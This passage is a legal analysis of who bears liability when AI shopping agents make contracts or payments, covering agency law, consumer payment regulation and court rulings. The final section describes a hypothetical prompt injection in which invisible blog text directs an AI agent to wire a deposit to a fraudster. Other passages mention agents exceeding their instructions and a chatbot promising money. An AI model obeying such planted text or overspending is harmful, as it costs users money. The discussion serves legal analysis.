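A Canadian tribunal also rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Article 10 of the Model Law is aimed at such excuses. A party that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences "on the sole ground that it used an automated system". UNCITRAL intends this to cover broken contracts as well as breaches of consumer law. The drafters considered a stronger rule requiring a system's operator to make sure the system complied with the law. They dropped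 it because the operator may be a third party, and their focus had moved to the people making the contract.

### Whose knowledge counts when nobody is watching?

Article 8 is easy to apply to Bakke because he is a person who knew what he was doing. But if a shop's checkout accepts the order for 25 pairs automatically, nobody at the shop knows about it until the parcel is packed, or perhaps later.

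UNCITRAL's working group discussed a rule for unexpected outcomes. One suggestion was that a person's state of mind could be inferred from how the system was designed and programmed, and from the circumstances in which the person put it into operation. The Commission eventually left out the rule and let judges decide, partly because national laws treat intention and knowledge in so many different ways. The suggestion would also have worked badly for most users of AI agents, since an agent's design shows what its provider intended rather than what the user did. The same difficulty arises in US election law, where some prohibitions depend on what a person knew.

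The best-known court ruling on this question is Singapore's Quoine v B2C2 (2020). Quoine ran a platform for trading bitcoin, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a technical fault cut the platform off from outside price data, and B2C2's algorithm began trading at a fallback price its programmer had set in advance. The platform's distorted prices then triggered margin calls, which require people trading with borrowed money to put up more security. These traders' algorithms sold at the best price available on the platform, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 gained millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin at a rate 250 times the market rate.

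Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued that human traders would have noticed the mistake, and that the courts should treat the algorithms like human legal agents, whose knowledge counts as their principals' knowledge. The Singapore courts refused because the programs were deterministic, had no minds of their own and had done exactly what their programmers told them. The relevant knowledge was therefore the programmer's.

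This reasoning is sensible for a trading algorithm with a fixed fallback price, because the programmer chose the price and could have thought about when it would apply. An AI agent has no fixed response, and its programmers work for the provider. An engineer at OpenAI would nearly always know nothing about a particular order for shoes. If only the programmer's knowledge counted, a sale between two AI agents could almost never be undone on the ground that one side knew of the other's mistake. A court could instead consider what the user knew when giving the instruction, or what a sensible person would have realised on seeing the order.

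Article 8 can apply even if the other party did not know the outcome was unexpected, since it is enough that a reasonable person in its situation would have known. This might have changed the result in Quoine. The traders could hardly have expected to sell at such a rate, and anyone watching the trades would have seen that something was wrong. But nobody was watching, and the Guide does not settle whether the reasonable person in B2C2's situation is watching or asleep while the algorithm trades. If courts assume that person is watching, automated shops will have a good reason to flag strange orders before shipping them.

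A platform can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing clear rules for reversing erroneous trades. Article 8 preserves such rules.

### Terms that businesses could adopt now

The European Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers and academics that drafts model rules, has worked on both consumer and business contracts. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) reports that the institute's members adopted model rules on "digital assistants" for consumers on 15 April 2025. The rules cover the effects of using an assistant to make contracts, and also the contract under which a company supplies the assistant. The Model Law leaves this relationship between user and provider to other law, but it is the one that matters most to a shopper whose AI agent has gone wrong. Like the Model Law, the institute's rules are only a model for legislation.

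In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer terms that businesses could put into their own contracts without waiting for legislation. The two academics are preparing the terms in collaboration with UNCITRAL. Their draft of 28 May 2026 is a working text that the European Law Institute has not approved.

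Defining an "unexpected outcome" is considered one of the most challenging parts of automated contracting. On the widest view, the term covers every kind of malfunction and error, and on the narrowest, only surprises that come from a system's ability to learn. The draft gives businesses three definitions to choose from. Suppose a café's AI agent orders 200 bags of coffee instead of 20, under a supply contract that allows orders of up to 500.

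- If "unexpected" means outside the limits in the contract, the order is not unexpected, because 200 is below 500.
- If it means something the parties could not reasonably have expected, the order probably qualifies, though a supplier used to large orders might disagree.
- If it means a departure from the limits or objectives that the user set for the system, the order clearly qualifies, because the café set the quantity at 20.

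The draft also has four versions of the term that decides whether the café must pay for an unexpected order.

| Version | When the café escapes the order | What the café has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The order meets the contract's definition of unexpected | Nothing further |
| B | The café could not reasonably have expected the order, and the supplier agrees to release it | Object promptly |
| C | The order meets the definition | Promptly reject or accept the order, though the draft attaches no consequence to silence |
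| D | The order meets the definition | Reject the order promptly, or pay for it |

None of the three definitions depends on whether the supplier knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. Under versions A, C and D, the café could therefore escape an order that looked normal to the supplier, which article 8 would not allow. This shifts considerable risk to sellers. A supplier that cannot see the café's settings would have good reason to insist on version B, or on a definition tied to limits written into the contract.

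Buyers take on duties in return. Under one optional term, each side promises that its system's settings match the contract. Under another, a business that uses a system the contract does not permit bears the consequences of whatever that system does, compensates the other side for its losses, and may lose the right to argue that an outcome was unexpected.

These terms suit businesses that deal with each other regularly and can negotiate, but a shopper buying shoes has to accept whatever terms the shop offers. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* lists consumer contracts as part of the same project, which runs until March 2027. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner warn that a consumer version would need adjusting to account for the law on unfair terms.

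## Can principal-agent law apply when the agent is not a person?

Under current US law, an AI agent cannot be a legal agent because only a person can be one. Courts are likely to treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. That can make it harder for the user to disown a purchase than it is for an employer whose employee exceeded their authority. Many scholars accept this result, but others doubt that rules made for tools like typewriters still suit software that uses discretion as an employee does.

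Suppose the shopper in the shoe example had given the card to a human assistant, asked for two pairs and received 25.

### When a human assistant buys 25 pairs

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the leading summary of the American rules. Under it, both the principal and the legal agent must show that they agree to the relationship, and the principal must have the right to control the agent. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, a Duke University law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes a case in which a sponsor gave a website operator $8,000. The operator was not the sponsor's legal agent because the sponsor had no right to control what appeared on the site.

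The assistant has actual authority to buy the shoes if they reasonably believe, from what the shopper has told or shown them, that the shopper wants them to. An assistant told to buy two pairs could hardly believe the shopper wanted 25. But the shopper need not have spelled out every detail. In Rasmusen's example, a department store's general manager can bind the store by hiring clerks even if nobody expressly granted that power.

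Apparent authority protects the shop. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the legal agent may act for the principal. The legal agent's own assurances don't count. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), which DeMott discusses, a man ordered old railcars by email from an address at a company that let him share its office. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued the company. The court ruled against the seller because otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as the president.

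An older case, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), went the other way. A record company had told its representative to promise singers payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the representative promised ordinary unconditional fees. The company had to honour them because the singers had no reason to suspect the limit. So if the shopper had introduced the assistant to the shop as the person who handles orders, the private instruction to buy two pairs might not protect the shopper. The shop would still have a difficulty, because an order for 25 pairs is odd enough to call for a question.

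Sometimes a legal agent buys in their own name, and the outsider does not know that a principal exists. Under the American Law Institute's rule, this undisclosed principal cannot rely on secret instructions that gave the legal agent less authority than the outsider would reasonably have expected if they had known about the principal.

A shopper can still be bound by a purchase that nobody authorised if they later ratify it. DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that a principal who later expresses assent is in the same position as if the legal agent had had actual authority from the start. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. A shopper who counts the 25 boxes and decides to keep them has ratified the order, but one who has not opened the parcel does not yet know enough to ratify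 it.

If the assistant had no authority and the shopper refuses to ratify the purchase, the shop can make a claim against the assistant. A person who claims to act for someone else implicitly warrants that they have the authority to do so. Garrett Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* notes that the person is liable if they lack it, even if they acted in good faith.

A principal can also be liable for wrongs that a legal agent commits. An employer is liable when an employee wrongs someone while doing assigned work, but not when the employee is on a "frolic", an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's. A principal who isn't an employer may also be liable for an agent's lie. In an example from Open Casebook, a bicycle owner tells customers that a helper will assist with a sale, and the owner is liable for fraud when the helper claims that the bicycle is made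 of vibranium, a fictional metal.

Principals can also be liable for their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising a legal agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes this primary liability from vicarious liability, which is responsibility for another person's act. It adds that someone harmed by a legal agent who carried out the principal's instructions can sue both.

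### The dog that bought beer

A comment in the Restatement states that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" under the common law. DeMott explains that a program is not a person who can hold rights and bear obligations, so it is an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or fax machine. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) applies the same rule even to programs that serve as intermediaries.

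Under the same comment, the user of a program that malfunctions bears the same consequences as the user of any other faulty instrument, even if the program fails "in ways unanticipated by its designer or user" (quoted in McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts*, 2024). The Restatement gives the example of a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch beer from a shopkeeper, who bills the owner. When the dog starts making trips on its own, the owner must pay for that beer too.

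An AI agent that buys 25 pairs looks much like the dog. If a human assistant had bought them, the shop would have to prove apparent authority, because the assistant plainly exceeded the instruction. If the AI agent is an instrument, the shopper's limit of two pairs is no longer part of the analysis, and the shopper has to argue mistake instead. DeMott also rejects any comparison between a malfunction and an employee's frolic. But the shopkeeper had dealt with the dog for some time, whereas a shop that receives a strange order from a new account has less reason to rely on it.

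The table sets out what happens to each rule when software replaces the assistant.

| Rule | With a human assistant | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | The assistant agrees to act under the shopper's control | Software cannot agree, so the only agreement is between the user and the provider |
| Actual authority | Turns on what the assistant reasonably believed | Software has no belief to examine, though a court could ask what a reasonable person would have understood |
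| Ratification | Makes an unauthorised order the shopper's | Adds little if the order is already the user's act |
| Loyalty | The assistant may not take a secret commission from the shop | Nobody owes the duty unless the provider does |
| Warranty of authority | The shop can sue the assistant | The shop can sue only the user or, perhaps, the provider |
| Employer's liability | Ends where a frolic begins | There is no frolic, because a malfunction counts as the user's |
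| Careless supervision | The shopper's own fault | Still the user's own fault |

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a legal agent, unlike software, agrees to be under the principal's control, and that the agent's other duties depend on this agreement. Those duties include acting loyally for the principal's benefit, staying within actual authority and following lawful instructions. A principal who loses money because a legal agent ignored an instruction can sue the agent, whereas the user of an AI agent can sue only its provider, usually under terms that the provider wrote.

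When software replaces a personal assistant, a shop loses a defendant who rarely had enough money to be worth suing. Losing a travel agent or broker as a defendant matters more, because they have businesses and often insurance that could cover a claim.

The provider is a legal person, so it could in principle be the user's legal agent even though its software cannot. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a company supplying AI software for screening job applicants acted as the employer's agent. A shopper would have to show that the provider agreed to act on the shopper's behalf and under the shopper's control, but a shopper who can instruct an AI agent does not control how the company runs it.

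If a court did accept the argument, a provider that steered purchases towards a partner for a fee would breach its duty of loyalty unless it had disclosed the relevant facts and the user had consented. The user in Proskauer's example, where a developer favours a partner with poor prices, would then have a better claim than under the electronic commerce statutes.

### Should software stay a tool?

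The simplest answer to these gaps is to leave the law as it is. If an AI agent is only a tool, a shop need not ask what the agent's user allowed it to do, and the user cannot blame the software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) collects the scholarship on both sides. Shawn Bayern defends the existing rule, arguing that agency law "needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms". Anthony Bellia thought that a relationship between a person and a bot with actual authority would not be recognisable as one between principal and agent.

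The rule also prevents abuse by principals. Desai and Riedl warn that if the law favoured principals in every respect, they could keep the profitable contracts made for them and disown the imprudent ones, and nobody could rely on a legal agent. A user would have a similar advantage if they could say "the software exceeded my instructions" whenever a price fell.

But the rule does not settle whether the software is the user's tool or the provider's, and it does not directly enforce limits that the other side can see. Suppose the shop can see from a signed mandate that the limit is two pairs, but accepts an order for 25 anyway. If a human assistant had placed the order, the shop could not enforce it, because it could not reasonably have believed that the assistant had authority. If the software is a tool, the shopper could probably avoid the order under the law of mistake, but would have more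 to prove.

### Borrowing the rules on authority

Some lawyers would therefore apply agency rules to AI agents by analogy. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, notes that these rules already allow for legal agents who use their own judgment and even act against instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote a book on the subject, see agency as a continuum, with the case for applying the doctrine growing stronger as software becomes more autonomous. The Restatement's comment leaves some room for this. Kolt points out that its description of programs as instruments begins with the words "at present", and that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship that disagreed.

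*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the analogy to a firm's customer service chatbot. The chatbot's scripts and protocols would define its actual authority, and what the firm had led customers to believe about it would define its apparent authority. A customer who relied on a promise the chatbot made through an official channel could then hold the firm to it, just as the singers held Edison's company to its representative's promise.

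The analogy fits less well when the AI agent acts for a buyer. When an agent logs in to a shopper's account, the shop often believes it is dealing with the shopper. It therefore has no belief about an agent's authority, which is what the doctrine of apparent authority protects. This is nearly the reverse of the undisclosed principal, since the shop knows who the customer is but doesn't know that an intermediary is involved. A court could reasonably hold that a shopper who hands over a login has vouched for whatever uses it, but that would stretch the existing rule.

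Simon Chesterman raises a more serious objection in a passage Kolt quotes. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law stops being useful where an AI agent's behaviour is most troubling. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the third party can sue that agent for breach of warranty. If courts applied the limits on authority to AI agents without the warranty, the third party would bear the loss and have nobody to sue. The analogy would work better if the provider had to warrant its software's authority, but agency doctrine does not impose that duty.

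### Judging AI agents by a standard of care

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, address the problem that many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, while AI agents do not have intentions as people do. If liability required intention, people might escape it by using software. They propose drawing on two techniques the law already uses. One is to ascribe an intention to an actor, for example by presuming that people who injure others meant the consequences. The other is to ignore intention and judge whether the conduct was reasonable.

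They argue that the law should do both with AI agents, while placing responsibility on people and companies. A firm should not "obtain a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent" for a human one. Someone whose AI agent makes a contract for them could not object that they did not know what it was doing. Firms that use AI for work requiring the highest loyalty, such as managing a client's money, would have to meet the same standard as before. People could also be liable for carelessly designing, training, supervising or hosting the software.

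The argument for not asking about an AI agent's state of mind is persuasive. Courts sometimes require proof of what a person actually knew because a stricter rule would scare people out of lawful conduct, such as criticising a politician. That concern does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be scared out of lawful conduct.

This approach suits Wagman's holiday example well. A court would ask whether a reasonable travel agent given the same instruction would have booked that weekend, rather than what the AI agent believed. It would still have to decide who owes the traveller that care. Ayres and Balkin mainly discuss defamation and copyright, where the victim is a stranger, and they divide the duties among designers, hosts and users according to their roles. Here the traveller is both the user who gave the instruction and the person who lost the money, so the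 most promising defendant would be the provider, whose terms may limit the claim.

### Giving AI agents legal duties

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, go further and would impose legal duties on AI agents themselves. O'Keefe is director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. The article calls such an agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law treats its acts as its own and gives it duties, but need not give it rights. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have rights but fewer duties than adults. O'Keefe and colleagues see no logical obstacle to giving AI agents duties without rights.

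The article uses an example to answer the claim that software is only a tool. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. AI agents can already read laws and reason about them to some degree. On states of mind, the article suggests treating an intention as a plan or disposition to pursue a goal, which a court could look for in software without deciding whether it is conscious.

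Since software cannot pay damages, the duties would be enforced through people. Developers and users would have to ensure that their AI agents follow the law, and could face liability or lose permission to deploy the agents if they failed to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that if an AI agent not designed to follow the law talks a person into a bad contract, that person could cancel it. This rule would matter in sales and fundraising, where the person at risk is usually the other party to the transaction.

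The proposal to give AI agents legal duties aims mainly at agents more capable than those of 2025, especially in government. It does less for ordinary commercial mistakes, because an agent that buys 25 pairs of shoes by mistake breaks no law. It also fits poorly with the electronic commerce statutes, which treat a purchase as the user's because the software is a tool. If the law treated the software's acts as its own, a user might try to deny responsibility for them. O'Keefe and colleagues reject that inference and say the duties would not shift responsibility away from people, but a legislature would need to state this in law.

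US negligence law is another obstacle because it recognises no general duty to avoid carelessly causing purely financial loss. This also limits Ayres and Balkin's approach, since many errors by AI shopping agents cause only financial loss. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest extending negligence to such losses when an AI agent has acted unlawfully, but this would exclude most cases in which the agent merely bought the wrong thing.

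None of these positions requires software to become a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that attributing an AI agent's conduct to people serves the practical purpose that personhood is supposed to serve. The law firm Jones Walker summarises the article as separating an entity's status from the attribution of its acts, which "can operate without status". *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems.

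In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. If an AI agent had legal personality without such an officeholder, a shop could sue it but could not collect from it.

### What courts have decided

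The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which Jake Moffatt sought a refund after relying on advice from the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88.

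Lerners, a Canadian law firm, notes that the tribunal called the airline's separate-entity argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot had authority to bind the airline. It found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it and loses money. This is one of the situations in which someone can be liable for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The result is close to what Ayres and Balkin propose, because the tribunal judged the airline's care rather than the chatbot's state of mind.

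Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling has limited weight. In an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal academic Steve Hedley described it as "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. It also concerned a firm's statement to a customer, which is a different situation from a user's own AI agent overspending.

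A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a user named Liang who asked an AI platform about universities and received the wrong location for a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, reasoning that AI cannot "make legally recognized expressions of intent", so its promise was not a binding offer from the company. The court also found that the developer had done enough by warning users about errors. Neither side appealed.

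Both decisions start from the premise that a chatbot is not a person. The Canadian decision therefore treated the chatbot's statement as the airline's own, while the Hangzhou court found that nobody had made the promise. The facts explain much of the difference. An airline's website is a natural place to learn its fares, but nobody should expect a chatbot to be able to bet its developer's money. A test of apparent authority would separate the two cases on that ground. The Hangzhou court's broader reasoning is harder to accept because, taken literally, it would cast doubt on any contract that software makes without a person involved.

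The most important American ruling so far concerns access to websites. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet whose AI agent logs in to customers' Amazon accounts, compares products and submits orders. Amazon sued under federal and Californian computer-access laws, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the AI agent off the site while the case continued. *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside on 4 August 2026. The court called the AI agent "a tool, not a person" for the purposes of the federal statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

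The decision rested partly on how Comet worked. Comet sent what was on the screen from the user's device to Perplexity, which returned instructions to that device, so Perplexity's servers never connected directly to Amazon's. The answer might therefore differ for an AI agent that visits shops from its provider's servers. The decision also left Amazon free to bring contract and other claims. It helps a shop argue that an order was the user's act, but it does not settle whether the user must pay for an order that went beyond their instructions.

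### Can less control mean less liability?

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law to understand the problems of AI agents but does not argue that it applies to them directly. He warns that applying it naively would reward neglect, and quotes Matthew Oliver, who wrote that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs because it controls, or has the right to control, how the employee works. A client usually isn't liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job. Suppose two firms let AI agents negotiate with suppliers, and both agents lie about having a cheaper offer. One firm sets limits and reads the messages, and the other never reads them. The careful firm resembles an employer and the careless one a client, so by this argument the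 careless firm is more likely to escape liability.

The incentive Oliver identifies, to exercise less control over AI agents, would be strong only if courts adopted the rule on employers without the rest of the law. The Restatement's test for employees covers a principal that "controls or has the right to control" the work, and a firm that can change its AI agent's settings or switch it off has that right even if it chooses not to use it. Failing to supervise is also a ground of liability, as Kolt acknowledges. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, sees the field as a way to ensure that people who act through others bear the consequences of that choice. If the software is an instrument, DeMott's rule makes the user responsible for a malfunction however little the user was watching.

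This incentive is more worrying when someone gives up the right of control altogether, for example by releasing an AI agent that nobody can stop, which raises the separate problem of ownerless agents. Providers may have a similar incentive. ZwillGen, a law firm, reads the Perplexity ruling as suggesting that a developer is not automatically responsible for an AI agent's activity, even if it built the agent and supplies instructions that help it perform the task. A provider that routes each action through the user's device may therefore be able to shift some legal responsibility to the user without making the software any safer.

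Negligence law is also limited because it covers only foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits software that is so hard to predict. Blycha and colleagues answer this kind of doubt by distinguishing the type of harm from the way it happens. Published incidents have shown that AI agents exceed their instructions, so a firm that deploys one should foresee that it may do so, even if nobody could have guessed how. This seems right for overspending, a familiar failure, but less certain for harms that no AI agent has caused before. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its models, may show how courts judge a provider's safeguards.

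Kolt would allocate liability according to how able each party was to prevent the harm and what resources it has to remedy the damage afterwards. Evidence of a party's ability to prevent harm would include access to safety test results and the power to change the AI agent's design or operation.

In the holiday example, the answer to both questions is probably the provider. It can test whether its AI agent confuses dates, and it can spread the cost of refunds over many customers. The traveller can do little more than write a clearer instruction and set a lower limit, and the airline could not have known which weekend the traveller wanted. If the traveller had typed the wrong date, the answer to the first question would change, because nobody else could have caught the error.

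The two questions can also have different answers. A large retailer might use an AI purchasing agent from a start-up with ten employees. The start-up could best have prevented a faulty order, but only the retailer could afford to pay for it. Kolt does not say which question matters more, and a court deciding an ordinary contract dispute would be reluctant to make a party pay because it is rich. A legislature could take ability to pay into account more easily, for example by requiring small providers to carry insurance before their AI agents spend other people's money.

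## Who bears the loss when an AI agent pays for the wrong thing?

Under US payment law, the user usually bears the loss. Federal rules protect people against payments they did not authorise, but offer little protection against a bad choice by someone they trusted to pay. The law treats an AI agent that books the wrong weekend much like a relative who borrows a card and overspends. If a fraudster tricks the AI agent, the user has a better claim, though its strength depends on the payment method.

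Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. Most bank transfers by businesses fall under article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial statute that every state has enacted.

Wagman's holiday example shows how these rules work. An AI agent with a $5,000 budget spends $2,000 on nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The traveller had given it permission to pay. The airline issued exactly the tickets the agent ordered and refuses a refund.

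### Debit cards and transfers

Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions* of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. "Person" means a human being or an organisation, which leaves out software.

If the AI agent is the traveller's tool, the traveller initiated the payment and the definition does not apply. A court might decide that the provider initiated it, since the provider is an organisation. But the traveller gave the provider an "access device", the regulation's term for a card, code or other means of reaching an account. The definition excludes transfers by anyone who received the device from the consumer. Under an official comment, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is also "fully liable" if that person exceeds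 the authority given. The traveller therefore bears the $2,000 loss in either case.

The consumer can end this exposure by telling the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. A user who tells only the provider, for example by disconnecting a card in its app, could still be liable if the AI agent somehow keeps paying.

Regulation E's limits on liability therefore matter mainly in cases of theft. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. After that, the ceiling rises to $500. Suppose a cardholder learns on Monday that a debit card is missing, and the thief has an AI agent buy a $1,200 laptop on Tuesday and a $900 phone on Thursday. If the cardholder calls the bank on Wednesday, they lose at most $50. If they wait until Friday, they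 could lose $500, provided the bank can show that an earlier call would have stopped the phone purchase.

The $50 is a maximum. In an example in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, the thief takes $35, so a consumer who reports in time owes $35.

If a bank statement shows an unauthorised transfer and the consumer does not report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, the consumer can be liable without limit for later transfers that a report would have prevented. This could affect people whose AI agents make many small purchases, because an unauthorised payment is easy to miss in a long statement.

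The same rules can apply to money that a user sets aside for an AI agent. Under Regulation E, a digital wallet that holds money for spending at many unrelated shops is generally an account, while one that only stores the details of other cards is not. If the traveller had loaded the $5,000 into the first kind of wallet, the company holding the money would owe the same protection against theft, but still none if the agent booked the wrong weekend.

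### Credit cards

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a charge is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. State law determines whether that authority existed. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives two examples of actual authority. An instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each gives the agent express authority, while a request for the regular grocery order every Sunday gives it implied authority to use some discretion in filling the order.

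A credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use cannot exceed $50, but the court in *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (1995) explained that the federal statute sets no limit on charges that a third party makes with actual, implied or apparent authority. The official comments apply the same rule to credit cards when relatives or co-workers exceed their authority, so the traveller owes the $2,000 on a credit card too.

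If the traveller disputes the charge as unauthorised, the card issuer must investigate reasonably before insisting on payment. The comments suggest comparing the purchase with the cardholder's past spending, checking where the goods went and asking what the cardholder knows about the person who used the card. These steps work well for detecting theft, but they would not reveal a misjudgement by the agent, because a ticket in the traveller's own name for a trip the traveller asked for looks genuine.

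Credit cards give the traveller one right that debit cards lack. If the cardholder tries in good faith to settle a dispute over goods or services and the merchant fails to resolve it, the cardholder may raise claims and defences against the card issuer and withhold payment. The price must generally exceed $50, and the transaction must have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase takes place. The right covers only what the cardholder still owes for the purchase, so someone who pays the bill in full before complaining loses the right.

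This right lets cardholders raise against the card issuer any claim they already have against the merchant, but does not give them a new one. The airline delivered the flights it sold, so the traveller has no claim to raise. The shopper whose AI agent ordered 25 pairs of shoes instead of two could raise mistake as a defence against the card issuer, if the law of mistake would let the shopper undo the order.

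The checked bags in Wagman's example are a less clear case. If the airline's AI agent misdescribed the new fare, the traveller might have a contract claim to raise with the card issuer. The regulation excludes tort claims, so a claim for deceit would not count.

According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, a credit cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrive as a "billing error", through a separate procedure. A debit cardholder with the same complaint depends mainly on the shop and the card network's rules.

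### Transfers by businesses

A business that uses an AI agent has less federal protection than a consumer. Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Regulation Z's $50 ceiling also applies to business credit cards, but a firm with at least ten employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up.

Article 4A governs most payments that a business orders its bank to send, such as wire transfers. The bank and its customer can agree on a "security procedure", often using passwords, codes or telephone calls, to check that a payment order comes from the customer or to detect errors in it. If the procedure is commercially reasonable, and the bank follows it in good faith and respects the customer's written restrictions, the bank can generally charge the customer even for an order that nobody authorised.

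Suppose a small firm gives an AI agent access to its bank account and a $5,000 budget for a staff retreat, and the agent wires $2,000 to an airline for flights on the wrong weekend. The order passes the security procedure because the firm supplied the credentials. The order is also hard to call unauthorised, because the firm told the agent to pay for flights.

Article 4A's special rule for erroneous orders covers only payments to the wrong recipient, payments of too much money and accidental duplicates. The retreat flights fit none of these, because the right airline received the right price. The error was in the purchase, so the firm bears the loss.

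If the AI agent had wired $20,000 instead of $2,000, the rule could help only if the bank had failed to follow an agreed procedure that would have caught the error. UETA has much the same rule for a shop that ignores an agreed spending limit.

### When a web page gives the instructions

An AI agent can mistake text on a web page for an instruction from its user. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting commands where the agent will read them. Suppose the traveller's AI agent opens a travel blog where a fraudster has placed invisible text instructing AI agents to secure any booking by sending a $2,000 deposit to a named account. The agent pays, and the fraudster empties the account before the traveller notices.

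In *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin expects fraud to shift from stolen credit cards to stolen or manipulated AI agents. A manipulated agent might make payments that follow its preset rules but are not what the user wanted. The traveller's deposit is an example, because it was below the $5,000 limit and apparently for a holiday.

Under Regulation E, who bears the loss depends on who initiated the transfer. The traveller can argue that the fraudster did. An attacker who takes over a banking app with malware plainly makes transfers without authority, and it should not matter much that the fraudster used words instead of code. The bank could reply that the traveller gave the AI agent access to the account and that the agent merely exceeded its authority. It could also compare the traveller to a customer whom a fraudster persuades to send money, because banks usually treat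 such payments as authorised.

The official comments only partly help the traveller. They treat a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud, but this fraudster never obtained a card or a code. National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* describes a court that let a consumer's lawsuit proceed because access obtained by fraud differs from access that a consumer legitimately grants and later revokes. The traveller had legitimately granted access to the provider and had given the fraudster none.

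The traveller's argument seems better. It is reasonable to hold people responsible for relatives and co-workers who overspend, since they chose those people and had some chance to judge them, but the traveller did not choose the fraudster. The comparison with a deceived customer is also weak, because the fraudster deceived the software and the traveller made no decision about the payment.

Regulation Z favours the traveller more clearly. Its comment on fraud covers a person who obtained the card "or otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud, which describes the blog's author well. The card issuer could argue that the AI agent had apparent authority, but that doctrine protects people who reasonably believe that someone has permission, and the fraudster knew that the traveller had given none. If the fraudster posed as a merchant and never provided the booking, the traveller could also dispute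 the charge on that ground.

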